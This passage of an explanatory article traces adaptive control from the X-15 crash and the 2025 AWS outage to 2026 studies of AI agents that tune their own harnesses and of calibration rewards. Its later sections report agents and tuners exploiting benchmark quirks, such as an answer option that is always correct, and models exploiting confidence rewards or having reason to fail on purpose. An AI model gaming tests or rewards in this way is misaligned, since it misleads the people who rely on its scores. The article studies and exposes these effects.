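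The adaptive controller contributed to the crash, but several other failures had to happen first. Control engineers sometimes retell the accident as if the controller alone caused it. The original accident board put more weight on the pilot, citing distraction, a misread instrument and possible vertigo. Popular Science's *In a Fight Between a Pilot and his Aircraft, Sometimes the Rocket Plane Wins* reports that the board recommended a heading display in the control room and medical screening for vertigo, neither of which would have changed the controller. Later researchers gave the machine a larger role. Orr, Statler and Barshi (2014), in *The X-15 3-65 Accident*, argue that electrical, control and instrument failures substantially influenced the decisions that led Adams to lose control. Dydek, Annaswamy and Lavretsky, in *Adaptive Control and the NASA X–15 Program*, reproduced the aircraft's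 abnormal behaviour in a simulation that included a detailed model of the MH-96.

Engineers had considered the MH-96's tendency to oscillate harmless on its own. Orr told NASA that designers who relied only on simulation might have missed the dangerous case. He and his colleagues found it by combining simulation with describing-function analysis, an older mathematical method for predicting when a system will oscillate.

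NASA kept working on adaptive control. For its Space Launch System rocket, engineers kept a controller with fixed gains and added an adaptive part that strengthens the response when the rocket strays too far from its course and weakens it when unwanted oscillations appear. In 2013 they tested the software on an F/A-18 jet over more than 100 simulated rocket trajectories. They also had evidence that fixed controllers have drawbacks. A review of launch-vehicle failures from 1990 to 2002 found that better guidance and control might have mitigated more than 40% of those that began with other malfunctions.

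### Compensation that hides a fault

A tuner that works well can also hide a problem. Suppose the gripper's pads lose 5% of their friction every week, and the controller presses harder to compensate. The force starts at 20 newtons and can rise to 40. For 13 weeks the robot drops no more parcels than usual, because the required force is still below the maximum:

20 / 0.95¹³ ≈ 39 newtons

In the fourteenth week the pads need 41 newtons, and parcels start to slip. If the force had stayed fixed, drops would probably have increased much earlier, while the pads still had some grip. Meyer's clutch controller could hide damage in the same way. It kept the health index close to plan after he cut away part of the felt, so an alarm triggered only by departures from the plan might never have sounded.

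In February 1985, a China Airlines Boeing 747 lost power in its outer right engine at 41,000 feet. The autopilot counteracted the uneven thrust and kept the aircraft roughly level while its speed fell. When the captain disconnected the autopilot, the aircraft rolled to the right and fell about 30,000 feet before the crew regained control. American investigators concluded that the autopilot had masked the approaching loss of control. The autopilot was not self-tuning, but a self-tuning controller can compensate for longer because it can also change how strongly it reacts.

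The owner can detect the hidden fault by monitoring the setting as well as the result. In the warehouse, the drop rate stays normal for 13 weeks, but the force is already 29% above its starting value after five weeks. An alarm at 30 newtons would go off in the eighth week and leave more than a month to replace the pads.

### Automatic systems that interfere with each other

Two tuners that are safe on their own can become unstable together. Suppose two programs read the same error and each applies a correction of 1.2 times its size. Either one alone would reduce the error to a fifth of its size at each step. Together they apply a correction of 2.4 times its size, which reverses the error's sign and makes it 40% larger at each step.

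Interacting programs also caused the outage at Amazon's cloud-computing business on 19 and 20 October 2025, which disrupted many websites and apps. According to Amazon, the fault began with DynamoDB, a database service that many other services depend on. Computers find DynamoDB through DNS, the internet directory that converts names into network addresses. A program called the planner monitored the available equipment and regularly produced new plans for the directory. Three copies of another program, the enactor, applied these plans independently, so that updates would continue if one failed.

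The failure took four steps:

1. One enactor confirmed that its plan was newer than the plan in use, but then suffered unusually long delays.
2. A second enactor applied a much newer plan and started to delete old ones.
3. The first enactor, still relying on its earlier check, replaced the newer plan with its own.
4. The second enactor deleted that plan because it was so old, which removed all of DynamoDB's addresses in the region.

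The directory was then in a state that the automation could not repair, and engineers had to restore it by hand.

Amazon's programs monitored equipment and changed the directory, but they did not learn new rules from experience. *From Network Automation to Trustworthy Autonomous Networking in the LLM Era* (Zhang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes such closed-loop automation, in which monitored results can trigger corrective actions, from systems that update their own models or strategies as conditions change. The outage is still relevant to self-tuning because the first enactor, like the gripper's controller, acted on outdated information. Programmers can fix such a fault by making each enactor repeat its check immediately before it changes the directory. If the programs had also changed their own rules, the programmers would have had to retest the programs together after each change.

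## Can an AI agent be trained to run itself more reliably?

The programs behind Amazon's outage followed rules that people had written. An AI agent can also rewrite its own rules, because many of them are plain text or short pieces of code that a language model can edit. Several research teams tried this in 2026, and their agents completed more tasks afterwards. In the most detailed study of the causes, the edits mainly stopped agents from getting stuck, while training the model did more to reduce poor work.

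### The harness and the weights

A tuner can change two parts of an agent, the model's weights and the harness around the model. The weights are the internal values that retraining alters. The harness includes instructions, tools, memory, checks, rules for retrying, and the code that runs one step after another.

Suppose an agent pays a customer's refund twice because the first payment timed out and it tried again. The owner could add a rule to the harness that makes the agent look up the payment record before any retry, or train the model on examples in which an agent looks first. The rule takes minutes to write, while training needs access to the weights, which users of commercial models seldom have. But a trained model can apply what it has learned in situations that no rule covers.

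Harness faults are common. *From Failed Trajectories to Reliable LLM Agents* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examined about 57,780 bug reports, code changes and other development records from 30 open-source agents. A language model sorted the records, with people checking its work, and 45% of them concerned the harness. All but one of the agents had faults in the control of their steps (such as endless retries or stopping too early), in their tools, and in the logs developers need to diagnose failures. The paper's repair program traces each failure to the responsible part of the harness before changing anything, and it improved performance by 6.3% to 18.4% on four benchmarks.

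### A model that edits its own harness

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Harness*, had a model improve the harness that it was running in, without help from people or from a stronger model. Each round has six steps:

1. The agent attempts a first set of tasks, and an automatic checker passes or fails each attempt.
2. An evaluation program groups the failures by cause. It records what the checker rejected, what the agent had been doing, and how that behaviour contributed. Two failures belong together only if all three match, so two timeouts go into different groups if one agent was searching endlessly and the other was waiting for a download.
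3. The same model reads a summary of the groups, the behaviour worth preserving and the edits already tried. It then proposes several small edits, each aimed at one cause.
4. The program tests every edit on the first set and on a second set of tasks, whose records the model never sees.
5. It accepts an edit only if neither set gets worse and at least one gets better.
6. It merges the accepted edits into the harness, and the next round begins.

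If ΔA and ΔB are the changes in the number of passes on the two sets, the rule in step 5 is

ΔA ≥ 0, ΔB ≥ 0 and max(ΔA, ΔB) > 0

The weights and the checker stay fixed. The researchers tested the method with three models on three benchmarks. One was Terminal-Bench 2.0, in which an agent uses a computer's command line for tasks such as building a program or extracting data from files. They used 64 of its 89 tasks.

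| Model | First set, before and after | Second set, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| MiniMax M2.5 | 43.0% → 50.0% | 40.5% → 61.9% |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 15.1% → 36.0% | 23.8% → 38.1% |
| GLM-5 | 47.7% → 57.0% | 42.9% → 57.1% |

Every model also improved on the other two benchmarks, but by very different amounts. On AppWorld, where an agent operates simulated apps, GLM-5's score rose from 41.1% to 77.8% on the second set. On SWE-bench Verified, which consists of real software bugs, it rose from 48.5% to 50.0%, or one more success in 66 attempts (two at each of 33 tasks).

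The edits that survived mostly added simple work habits. MiniMax M2.5 had spent one task exploring a dataset and stopped without writing the answer file, so one edit added an instruction to create a first version of the required output as early as possible. Another made the harness remind the model, after 50 tool messages, to stop repeating a failed approach and take the smallest remaining step. Qwen3.5 had written a required script, failed several times to fix it, then deleted it and stopped. Its new harness required it to recreate a missing file at once and barred it from repeating a failed command unchanged or exploring for more than three steps in a row. GLM-5's new instructions dealt with the problem of tools installed in one command session being missing from the next.

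These scores somewhat overstate how well the method works. The model never saw the second set, but step 5 used it to choose among the edits, and an edit with no effect would pass that step by luck about a quarter of the time. The starting harness was also deliberately bare, with a few lines of instructions and basic tools for files and commands, so many easy improvements were available.

### Edits that hold up on other tasks

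Park, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *AutoSaddler*, separated their tasks more strictly. For software repairs, the tuner learned from failures in one program, a web browser, and chose among candidate harnesses by their scores on two others. The researchers tested the winner on three more programs that they had not used for tuning. Both the agent and the tuner ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6.

AutoSaddler works on small batches of tasks. A diagnosing agent searches the records of failed attempts and the harness's code, then writes a correction. If the correction helps on the same batch, AutoSaddler also tries it on the development tasks, which it uses to choose between candidate harnesses. Another agent notes which tasks the change fixed and which it broke. The next candidate can combine parts of any earlier harnesses.

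The success rate on unseen tasks rose from 37.3% to 46.9% for software repairs and from 40% to 50% on 40 tasks from Terminal-Bench. On GAIA2, where the agent acts as an assistant on a simulated smartphone, it rose from 53.0% to 62.0%. A second, independent tuning run on GAIA2 reached only 58.6%, so a few points of any single result may be due to chance. The tuned harness also raised the score of a smaller model, Claude Haiku 4.5, by 5.6 points without further tuning, which suggests that some of the edits fixed problems in the harness itself and did not just suit one model.

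To find out which parts of the method mattered, Park and colleagues removed them one at a time:

| Version tested on GAIA2 | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Untuned agent | 53.0% |
| Full AutoSaddler | 62.0% |
| A single reading of the failure record replaces the detailed diagnosis | 57.8% |
| The tuner may edit anything, without set categories or phases | 56.9% |
| No test on the development tasks and no notes on what each change broke | 50.6% |

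The last version did worse than the untuned agent. It repaired about as many failures as the full method, but it broke more tasks that had worked before. At one point its tuner added a tool for sending progress messages and forced the agent to use it instead of the ordinary messaging tool. In the next round, the share of previously solved development tasks that failed rose from 8% to 22%. The full method made a similar mistake early on, but it used its record of broken tasks to reject the change.

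Changes to tools and code repaired about as many failures as changes to wording (55% against 58%), but broke about half as many working tasks (8% against 17%). But when a tuner could edit anything, 91.5% of its changes were to wording.

Some failures should not lead to an edit, because the harness could not reasonably have prevented the model's mistake. *ECDYSIS* (Yue, Cui and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from τ²-bench, a newer version of the simulated customer-service desk. A customer returned an item without saying where the refund should go, and the agent chose a gift card when the expected answer was the original payment method. The tuner responded by blocking all gift-card refunds. This edit would have prevented that failure but caused new ones, because the shop's policy allows gift-card refunds when a customer asks for them.

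The Ecdysis method pools the failures from a whole round and prioritizes causes that appear in at least two tasks, keeping single-task failures as supporting evidence. Three AI roles then debate the diagnosis, a fourth writes a specification, and a coding agent makes the edit. A different model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, fills all these roles, so the agent is not tuning itself in the strict sense.

People had already optimised the starting harness, so improving it was a harder test than improving a bare one. It was then tuned on the failures of one small model and tested with five models on three sets of unseen tasks. The original harness averaged 60.2%. A tuner that edited after each failure lowered this to 58.7%, while Ecdysis raised it to 69.6%.

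The debate was as important as the pooling. The team examined each edit and judged whether it repaired the harness or compensated for the model's weaknesses. Compensating edits made up 60% of the total when the tuner responded to every failure. Pooling alone raised the share to 76%, since a model's bad habits recur across tasks just as faults in the harness do. Adding the debate lowered it to 45%. One typical repair involved an airline agent that looked up a customer's baggage by submitting an "update" with the same number of bags. Each update created an extra payment entry that could distort a later refund. The new harness rejected updates that changed nothing and pointed the agent to the tool for reading a booking.

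### Getting stuck and planning badly

In *Harness Evolution Hits a Ceiling*, Tian, Hu and colleagues (2026) asked which failures a better harness can repair and which need a better model. Their main test was DeepPlanning, in which an agent looks up flights, hotels and sights, then writes a multi-day travel plan. A program scores the plan against fixed requirements. They used 48 tasks for tuning and held out 72 others for the final measurements. They averaged every score over four runs and treated differences below 0.035 as noise.

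They sorted every run with a score below 0.5 by the first warning sign that applied:

- An evidence failure contains a plan in which at least half of the factual claims have no support in anything the agent looked up.
- A process failure is a run in which the harness itself blocked the agent, or the agent repeated the same call three or more times or used up at least 90% of its steps.
- A content failure shows none of these signs. In nearly all such cases the agent delivered a plan, and the plan was poor.

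An undelivered plan scores zero, so the average score is a simple product:

score = share of plans delivered × average score of the delivered plans

In each round, another model, Kimi K3, read a summary of the agent's failures and proposed two changes to the harness. A fixed set of rules determined whether either change was acceptable, and the researchers took new measurements of the new harness before the next round. They did this for two small models, Qwen3.5-4B and Qwen3.5-9B, which have about 4 and 9 billion weights.

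| | 4B, before and after | 9B, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Score on held-out tasks | 0.16 → 0.30 | 0.32 → 0.44 |
| Plans delivered on held-out tasks | 55% → 90% | 97% → 99% |
| Process failures on tuning tasks | 67% → 37% | 41% → 17% |
| Content failures on tuning tasks | 10% → 28% | 27% → 25% |

The smaller model had mostly been getting stuck, and the new harness got it to finish, but its plans weren't noticeably better. On tasks where the agent delivered a plan both with the full evolved harness and without any such support, the scores differed by only 0.01 to 0.02. Content failures almost tripled because many runs that used to end in a loop now ended in a poor plan.

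The larger model already delivered nearly all its plans. Its process failures fell too, and the average score of its delivered plans rose from 0.31 to 0.39 on the tuning tasks. Its content failures hardly changed, and the share of runs with mostly unsupported claims rose from 5% to 18%.

Tian and colleagues then removed parts of each finished harness to see which ones the agent needed. For the larger model, the useful parts were a running record of the facts it had found and a file of lessons from earlier failures. The smaller model needed its lessons file and three tools that Kimi K3 had created, including one that checked whether a plan was complete. Removing rules that blocked or interrupted the agent made no measurable difference, except that the smaller model's delivery rate on held-out tasks dropped from 88% to 73% without the check that ran before it could finish.

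Content failures probably persisted because the summary given to the tuner, Kimi K3, began with statistics about the blocking rules and never showed which of the scorer's requirements the plans had failed. For example, the larger model submitted several drafts of a plan in about a quarter of its runs. The scorer detected this fault, but the summary omitted it, and no edit reduced it. However, when the researchers first tried giving the tuner such details, with a different model, they found no clear gain.

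A better harness also does little for a model that cannot do the job. Three other small models delivered plans that scored only 0.13 to 0.17 at the start, and harness changes produced no measurable improvement. The share of plans that MiniCPM5-2B delivered rose from 61% to 71%, but the average score of its delivered plans fell from 0.173 to 0.156, and its overall score stayed at 0.11.

### Training the model on its own best runs

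The evolved harness also produced good training examples. Tian and colleagues ran each model with its new harness 8 or 12 times on every tuning task and kept up to three of the best runs per task if they scored above a threshold. This gave 82 runs for the smaller model and 98 for the larger one. They then trained each model to reproduce its own successful steps using LoRA, which trains a small set of additional weights and leaves the original ones unchanged.

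They tested the original and the trained weights with both harnesses. The scores are for the held-out tasks:

| | 4B | 9B |
|---|---|---|
| Original harness, original weights | 0.16 | 0.32 |
| Evolved harness, original weights | 0.30 | 0.44 |
| Original harness, trained weights | 0.29 | 0.45 |
| Evolved harness, trained weights | 0.38 | 0.45 |

Models with trained weights and the original harness did about as well as models with the original weights and the evolved harness. Training had given them the benefit of the evolved harness, so they no longer needed it. For the smaller model the two improvements added up, but the larger model did no better with both than with either one.

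Training fixed different failures in the two models. With the original harness, the smaller model's deliveries on held-out tasks rose from 55% to 78% and its loops fell from 65% to 45% of runs, so it had learned much the same habits from training as from the evolved harness. The larger model's loops barely changed, but its content failures fell from 28% to 5% of runs, and the share of runs with a good plan rose from 28% to 53%. The researchers conclude that owners should edit the harness to fix process failures and train the weights to fix content failures. The evidence for training the weights comes only from the larger model, since the smaller one's content failures did not fall.

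The researchers checked whether the content of the runs mattered by training a placebo version of the larger model on the same runs with the model's responses shuffled, so that each response followed the wrong situation. Its held-out score fell from 0.38 to 0.15, compared with 0.43 after real training, and it took 52 to 65 steps where the untrained model took 19. The content did matter, but training on mismatched responses could be expected to do harm. Training on the best runs from the original harness would test more directly whether the evolved harness was necessary.

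Some gains could not be trained into the model's weights. On WebArena-Lite, where an agent carries out tasks on websites, the same tuning method raised the larger model's score on 117 unseen tasks from 0.26 to 0.34. Most of the improvement during tuning came from one edit, which showed the model the last two web pages in full instead of only one. Weights trained on the resulting runs brought no gain with either harness. Although a model can learn to stop repeating itself, it cannot learn to recall a page that is missing from its input.

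Chen, Xiao and colleagues (2026) alternate the two methods in *Co-Harness*. They repair the harness, train the model on runs from the repaired harness, and then look for faults that the stronger model exposes. Their diagnosing program can also attribute a failure to the model itself, so that the failure doesn't prompt a harness edit. After two rounds, two models' accuracy on three mathematics competitions had risen by an average of 20.4 percentage points. The baseline was a harness that the method had already repaired once, so the gain came mainly from training.

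### Training a model to know when it is unsure

Ordinary training discourages a model from admitting that it doesn't know an answer. If a correct answer earns 1 point and anything else earns 0, a guess with a 5% chance of being right earns 0.05 points on average, while "I don't know" earns nothing. *Reaching Beyond the Mode* (2026) describes this incentive to guess as a key limitation of training on right-or-wrong rewards.

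Damani and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, changed the reward. Their method is called RLCR, short for reinforcement learning with calibration rewards. The model gives an answer and a confidence q between 0 and 1, and earns

reward = c − (q − c)²

where c is 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it is wrong. A correct answer with full confidence earns 1, a wrong answer with full confidence loses 1, and a wrong answer with no confidence earns 0. Suppose a model's answer has a 70% chance of being right:

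| Stated confidence | Average reward |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.45 |
| 70% | 0.49 |
| 100% | 0.40 |

The model gets the highest average reward by stating its true chance of success, p. That average is p², which rises with p, so the model also does best to choose the answer most likely to be right. More informative confidence also raises the reward. Of the two agents from the earlier comparison that each complete 70 jobs in 100, the one that states 70% every time would average 0.49 per job, while the one whose confidence helps a supervisor find the failures would average 0.55.

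The squared penalty is important because it can never exceed 1. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) explains that a logarithmic penalty, which also rewards honesty but has no upper limit, can make it better for a model to fail on purpose. Under that penalty, an honest answer with a 50% chance of being right would score 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19 on average, while a deliberately wrong answer with zero confidence would score 0. With the squared penalty, the honest answer scores 0.25 on average, which is better than failing on purpose.

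Damani and colleagues proved that any bounded penalty that favours honest reports of confidence leads to answers that are both accurate and well calibrated, provided training finds the best policy. In their experiments, RLCR greatly improved calibration and kept accuracy high, even on kinds of question not used in training. It did better than ordinary reinforcement learning and separate programs trained to judge the model's answers afterwards. Giving more weight to confident answers when combining several attempts also improved accuracy.

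The choice of reward matters in practice. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) found that models exploited the confidence part of the reward on practical datasets, which the earlier experiments had not shown. An owner who trains an agent for confidence calibration should therefore keep checking its accuracy separately.

Once the figures are trustworthy, the owner can calculate when the agent should ask. It should hand a job over when

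(1 − q) × cost of an error > cost of a review

If a wrong refund costs $40 and a review costs $4, the agent should send a refund to a reviewer whenever it is less than 90% confident that the refund is correct. This assumes that the reviewer catches the error and that the agent states its confidence before it pays.

The RLCR experiments used questions with a single answer, whereas an agent may make dozens of tool calls before it finishes. *Language Agents for Hypothesis-driven Clinical Decision Making with Reinforcement Learning* (2025) moves closer to real agents by training a clinical decision agent. When the agent is highly confident, it receives a large reward if its answer is right and a large penalty if it is wrong. Like RLCR, this method requires only a record of which answers were correct, so nobody has to tell the model how confident it should have been.

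### Higher pass rates without more consistency

Most of these projects tuned for the average pass rate, which can rise while an agent becomes less predictable. Suppose an agent fails a task in all five attempts before tuning and succeeds in three of five afterward. Its pass rate on that task rises from 0% to 60%, but its outcome consistency, as Rabanser and colleagues calculate it, falls from 1 to 0.04.

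A stricter measure, Pass^k, estimates the chance that k attempts at the same task all succeed. *WRIT* (2026), which trains customer-service agents on synthetic conversations, gives the formula for a task with c successes in n attempts:

Pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k)

C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k attempts from n. An agent that succeeds in three of four attempts has a Pass^1 of 75%. Three of the six pairs of attempts contain two successes, so its Pass^2 is 50%. Its Pass^4 is zero because one of the four attempts failed.

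Yue and colleagues report that, with Ecdysis's tuned harness, agents passed 69.6% of attempts and solved 60.0% of tasks in all three attempts. If every attempt had carried the same independent risk of failure, agents would have solved only 34% of tasks all three times, so most of the failures were concentrated in particular tasks. Agents were more successful than with the human-optimised harness and slightly more consistent, as the share of tasks they passed on some attempts but failed on others fell from 21% to 18%.

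In another test, they compared a harness tuned on just five carefully chosen tasks with the one tuned after every failure, and the two measures moved in opposite directions. The five-task harness had the higher average, 71.7% against 65.0%, but it solved fewer tasks in all three attempts, 45% against 55%. The percentages fit a test of 20 tasks, so the second gap amounts to two tasks and may be due to chance, but an owner who looked only at the average would not have seen it.

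Researchers have started to design training signals for consistency. *Recursive Semantic Divergence for LLM Agent Consistency* (2026) proposes a measure that compares an agent's behaviour across runs whose histories are identical up to the point of comparison. It borrows from reinforcement learning the idea that two states are similar if they lead to equivalent behaviour. The measure does not require a right answer, so a tuner could use it on jobs that no checker can score. But as with outcome consistency, an agent that always makes the same mistake scores well.

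Pass^k avoids that problem because it counts only successes. An owner could use Pass^3 instead of the average to decide whether to accept an edit, but it needs three attempts to produce one result per task. With 20 tasks, a single unlucky attempt can lower Pass^3 by five percentage points, but it lowers the average by less than two.

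## How much of the reported gain survives a fair test?

In the projects described so far, tuning raised agents' scores by 1 to 37 percentage points. A score can rise because the harness improved, but also because the tuner kept a lucky result, learned a quirk of the test, or gave the agent more attempts at each task. Quirks and extra attempts accounted for about two-thirds of the average gain in the broadest study that separated them from other improvements. On software repairs, most of the gain remained, although some disappeared on new tasks.

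### Why the best score is too high

Suppose an agent passes half of all tasks, and a tuner tests ten edits that make no difference, each on 16 tasks. The agent will pass eight on average, but by chance it will pass six with some edits and ten with others. On average, the best of the ten edits passes 11, so the tuner keeps that edit and records a rise from 50% to 69%. On new tasks the agent still passes half. Statisticians call this the winner's curse. With 256 tasks per edit, the best would score only about 55%.

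Tian and colleagues, who tuned the travel-planning agent, give an upper limit on this error:

average overstatement ≤ s · √(2 ln K)

If each of K candidates gets a score with noise of standard deviation s, the winner's error cannot exceed the largest of the K errors. If the noise has tails no heavier than a normal distribution's, that largest error averages at most s · √(2 ln K).

Their scores ran from 0 to 1, with a noise of 0.023 per run, and each tuning project produced between 10 and about 30 candidates:

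0.023 · √(2 ln 10) ≈ 0.049

0.023 · √(2 ln 30) ≈ 0.060

A tuner that relied on single runs could report a gain of 0.05 to 0.06 from edits that did nothing. The larger of the two main models gained only 0.056 on the tuning tasks. Averaging four runs halves the noise and lowers the possible false gain to between 0.025 and 0.030. Measuring again after each accepted edit also kept a lucky score from becoming the baseline for the next round.

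The formula overstates the typical error, since the largest of ten normally distributed errors averages 1.54 · s, or 0.035 here. But it accounts only for random variation between repeated runs on the same tasks. An edit may also help only on those tasks, and detecting that requires testing it on new ones.

### Sixteen tasks or 256

In *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, Hu and Tang (2026) measured the whole error by checking the results on 600 tasks that the tuner never used. They had small language models rewrite their own instructions for sorting questions into types (TREC), recognising bank customers' requests (Banking77) and solving school mathematics problems (GSM8K). In each round the model wrote four new versions, and the tuner kept the best one if it beat the current version on a fixed set of selection tasks.

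The researchers wrote down their hypotheses before running the main experiment. With 16 selection tasks, the tuner's final score was 13 to 20 points higher than the accuracy on the 600 held-out tasks, and with 256 it was 1 to 5 points higher.

They then repeated the test with a newer model, Qwen3.5-4B, starting from an instruction that was already good. They also tested GEPA, a published tuner in which one model rewrites the instructions of another:

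| Tuner and task | Selection tasks | Gain the tuner recorded | Gain on held-out tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B, TREC | 16 | 12.5 | −2.2 |
| Qwen3.5-4B, TREC | 256 | 5.4 | 4.3 |
| Qwen3.5-4B, Banking77 | 16 | 14.1 | 0.0 |
| Qwen3.5-4B, Banking77 | 256 | 3.3 | 1.8 |
| GEPA, TREC | 16 | 38.8 | 19.2 |
| GEPA, Banking77 | 16 | 18.8 | 1.2 |

The GEPA paper reports accuracy on separate test sets, so these figures don't contradict its claims. They show what an owner would believe after reading only the tuner's log.

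The error is worse when most edits do harm. In the experiments that started from a one-sentence instruction, the first rewrite often helped, but only 4% to 39% of later rewrites did. Suppose an edit lowers an agent's true score by 5 points, and the noise in the comparison is also 5 points. The edit will still look like an improvement about one time in six, and in those cases the tuner will record an average gain of 2.6 points.

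None of the stricter acceptance rules that Hu and Tang tried did better over a whole run than simply keeping whichever version scored higher. One rule, which chose a version on half of the selection tasks and confirmed it on the other half, finished 1.6 points behind, a gap that could be due to chance. Standard significance tests lost 7 to 12 points of real improvement on TREC because they rejected good edits as well as bad ones. The simple rule may already be stricter than it looks, since a version that won by luck leaves an inflated score for the next one to beat.

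A separate check on 64 tasks that the tuner had never used was more useful. Hu and Tang scored the original and current instructions on these tasks, using a tenth of the resources that tuning required. This removed the average bias and reduced the typical error in the reported gain from 15.5 points to 5.7, which is still too large to confirm a gain of 5 points. The experiments covered single answers, and an agent's longer runs add more noise.

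### When the tuner uses the test set

Self-Harness, in which a model edits its own harness, uses its second set of tasks to choose among the edits, so that set can't serve as an untouched test. Its Terminal-Bench percentages on that set are consistent with 42 attempts, which would give each score a standard error of nearly 8 points. With that much noise, the best of ten useless edits could appear to gain about 12 points. Its largest gain on that set, 21 points, is probably not all luck, but we can't tell from the scores how much of it is luck.

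Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Verify Smarter, Evolve Further*, ran Self-Harness and three other tuners with test tasks that none of them could use. Each tuner had 30 tasks to learn from. The tests covered three widely used agent programs (OpenCode, Codex and Pi) on four benchmarks, and every agent ran on the same DeepSeek model. The averages below follow from the published scores:

| Tuner | Average change in test score (points) | Most attempts allowed during tuning |
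|---|---|---|
| Self-Harness | −1.6 | 4,800 |
| Meta-Harness | −1.3 | 660 |
| HarnessFix | +2.0 | 300 |
| HarnessLens | +4.3 | 200 |

Meta-Harness lets a model search all earlier versions of the harness, along with their scores and records. HarnessFix, by Chen and colleagues, traces each failure to a part of the harness. Together, Self-Harness and Meta-Harness left the agent performing worse than it did with the starting harness in 12 of 24 comparisons, better in six and the same in six.

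HarnessLens is the researchers' own method, so they had an interest in the result. Each comparison also uses only a few dozen tasks, so a second test could easily reverse it. Still, the two methods showed no average improvement across 24 comparisons, which is a poor result given the large gains reported for them.

More testing did not protect Self-Harness. Xu and colleagues blame testing every edit on the same fixed set of tasks, because most of those tasks are unrelated to what the edit changes and only add noise. HarnessLens picks tasks related to the edit and compares the records of runs with and without it to check whether the edit caused the improvement. It then repeats the comparison on mostly unused tasks. If no edit passes, it returns the original harness, which partly explains why it never did worse than the original. When the researchers simply compared pass rates instead of studying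 the records, the gain vanished on two of three benchmarks and halved on the third.

### Splitting a gain into its causes

Even an untouched test set can mislead if its tasks share a flaw with the tuning tasks, or if the tuned agent spends more computation on each task. Ding, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Harness-Delta Attribution*, separate these effects by testing two additional versions of the agent. One has the original harness and as much computation as the tuned harness uses. The other has the tuned harness with its shortcuts switched off. If S is the score on the tuning tasks, the gain splits into three parts:

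extra computation = S(original, more computation) − S(original)

overfitting = S(tuned) − S(tuned, shortcuts off)

remainder = S(tuned, shortcuts off) − S(original, more computation)

An AI agent searches for shortcuts, and a person reviews its findings. A shortcut is a mechanism that exploits a pattern in the benchmark but does not help with the job in general. Since the search can miss some shortcuts, the overfitting figure is a minimum, and the gain left after subtracting it is a maximum.

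In one case, Meta-Harness raised a small Qwen model's success rate on software repairs by 27.1 points, or 13 of the 48 tuning tasks. The split was 23% overfitting, 23% extra computation and 54% remainder:

- Three tasks depended on a rule that warned the model when its repair added 12 or more lines or deleted eight or more. The tuner had derived these limits from the tuning tasks, where correct repairs were short. A real bug may need a longer one.
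- Three more came from extra computation. The tuned harness called the model 1.44 times as often, and the original harness solved as many additional tasks with three attempts instead of two.
- The other seven came from changes such as a message telling the model that its command had not altered any file. Such a message could help with any repair.

Ding and colleagues examined 25 combinations of tuner, model and benchmark, and 21 of them showed a statistically significant gain on the tuning tasks. On average, overfitting explained 54% of the gain and extra computation explained 14%, leaving 32% explained by neither. Together, they explained more than half of the gain in 14 of the 21 combinations.

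These averages depend heavily on the choice of benchmarks, as the same figures show when averaged for each one:

| Benchmark | Significant gains | Overfitting | Extra computation | Remainder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld (simulated housework) | 6 | 89% | 0% | 11% |
| LiveMath (multiple-choice mathematics) | 7 | 83% | 7% | 10% |
| CREATE (creative associations) | 3 | 0% | 75% | 25% |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repairs) | 5 | 5% | 6% | 90% |

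In LiveMath, 21 of the 35 tuning questions included an option saying that another option is correct but a stronger result can be proved. That option was always the right answer. Three tuners discovered this and told the agent to favour it. The same option appeared in 53 of the 124 test questions and was again always right, so the test did not expose the trick. With its tuned harness, the smallest model answered all 53 of those questions correctly, but only 31% of the others.

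### The harness that stopped calling its model

In ALFWorld, the agent has to find objects in a simulated house and do things with them, such as washing a mug and putting it in a cupboard. Meta-Harness expanded the harness for a very small model from 66 lines of code to 503. The new code contained a table of where 47 kinds of object are usually found and fixed procedures, such as using the microwave to heat something. This code chose every action without calling the model. The harness succeeded in all the tuning games and in 93.3% of held-out games.

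Ding and colleagues attribute the whole gain to overfitting, which is fair if the claim is that tuning made an AI agent better at planning. But if the stated job was to win these games, the owner has a cheap and highly reliable program. It stops being reliable when the conditions change, for instance if the instructions are worded differently, because the code recognises tasks by matching fixed phrases. The knowledge of where objects belong probably came from Claude Opus 4.8, the much stronger model that wrote the code, and not from the failures it studied.

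### Spending the same computation on more attempts

An owner could skip tuning and let the agent try each task several times. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents*, compared the two uses of computation on the 89 tasks of Terminal-Bench 2.1, with a budget of five attempts per task. The scores are averages for Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4 mini:

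| Method | Without test results | With test results |
|---|---|---|
| One attempt with the original harness | 68.2% | 67.6% |
| Five independent attempts | 72.3% | 82.0% |
| Five attempts, each revising the last | 69.3% | 87.1% |
| One harness for all tasks, tuned over five rounds | 67.4% | 79.0% |
| A separate harness for each task, revised after each attempt | 71.8% | 85.6% |

In the middle column, the agent had to judge its own work. In the last column, it could see whether each attempt had passed, and a task counted as solved if any of the five attempts passed. Tuning one harness for all tasks was the weakest use of five attempts in both columns. A single attempt with the best tuned harness succeeded 69.7% of the time, 2.1 points above the original harness, so most of the rise to 79.0% came from having five attempts.

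This comparison puts tuning at a disadvantage in one respect. Extra attempts use more compute on every future job, and few real jobs come with a test that identifies the successful attempt. Some actions, such as paying a refund, also can't be repeated to find the best result. Tuning a harness requires only one search if the improvements carry over to new jobs. Wang and colleagues tested this by tuning on 45 tasks, using 10 more to choose among the harnesses, and testing on the remaining 34. The average score on those 34 tasks was 63.2% both before and after tuning.

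With 34 tasks, the test could have missed an improvement of a few points. Park and colleagues' AutoSaddler did gain 10 points on unseen tasks from the same family of benchmarks, but that was only four tasks. The two results are compatible with a modest real gain or with none.

Repeated attempts can make a set of harnesses look much better than any single one. In *HELIX*, Fan and Huang (2026) tried 65 harnesses on the same programming tasks. The best one solved 4% more tasks than the standard harness. If a task counts as solved when any of the 65 solved it, the set solved up to 58% more. To get that result, an owner would have to know in advance which harness to use for each task.

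### Games where revising the harness won

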